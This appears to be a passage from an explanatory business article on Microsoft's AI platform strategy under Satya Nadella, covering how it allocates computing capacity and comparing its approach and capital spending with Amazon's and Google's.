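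Some commentators largely accept the platform argument. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns AI dominance could 'hollow out entire industries'* (Moore, 2026) presented the June essay as a warning about giving AI models too much control and information. Ojha thought it self-interested but probably right. Nadella has been consistent, and on the July earnings call he again described models as "an input, not some extraction of the knowledge of the enterprise", CRN reported.

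How Microsoft divides scarce computing capacity is better evidence of its sincerity than its speeches. It reportedly gives Copilot capacity before Azure customers, which counts against the platform reading. But it gave Foundry's customers some of the GPU capacity that its engineers freed in the September quarter, and Hood said the company tries to do this whenever it can. Foundry is very profitable at the moment, so this choice doesn't prove much about motives, though it suggests that serving outside builders is currently also good for profits. It would be a harder test if Microsoft had to give up Copilot sales to keep a competing product running on Azure.

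### How do Amazon and Google compare?

Amazon's plans are the most like Microsoft's. Its cloud service sells models from many developers, and it has a large stake in Anthropic. Chief executive Andy Jassy argued in his April 2025 letter to shareholders, 18 months before Nadella's, that AI didn't have to be as expensive as it was. He blamed chips for most of the cost and promoted Amazon's own Trainium chips as a cheaper alternative. He also expected lower prices to increase customers' total spending, as they had in cloud computing. The economics in Nadella's letter are therefore not distinctive, but he adds the claim that outside companies should gain more from the platform than its owner does.

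Google describes its approach as "full stack". It designs its own chips, called TPUs, trains the Gemini models and puts them into products such as Search that already have billions of users. Google can therefore improve a leading model together with the chip that runs it, whereas Microsoft still gets many of its best models from companies that compete with it. Google's approach is less reassuring to a customer worried about relying on one supplier, though Google also sells other developers' models and rents its chips to Anthropic.

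Microsoft is not the biggest spender among its peers. Herrera expects capital expenditure by Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, to total more than $700 billion in 2026. Microsoft's share is about $170 billion and Meta's is at most $145 billion, which leaves at least $385 billion for Amazon and Alphabet, or more than $190 billion each on average. The real gap is probably smaller, because Microsoft's total excludes some leases now that it assumes a longer life for its buildings, and because it rents a good deal of capacity from other firms.
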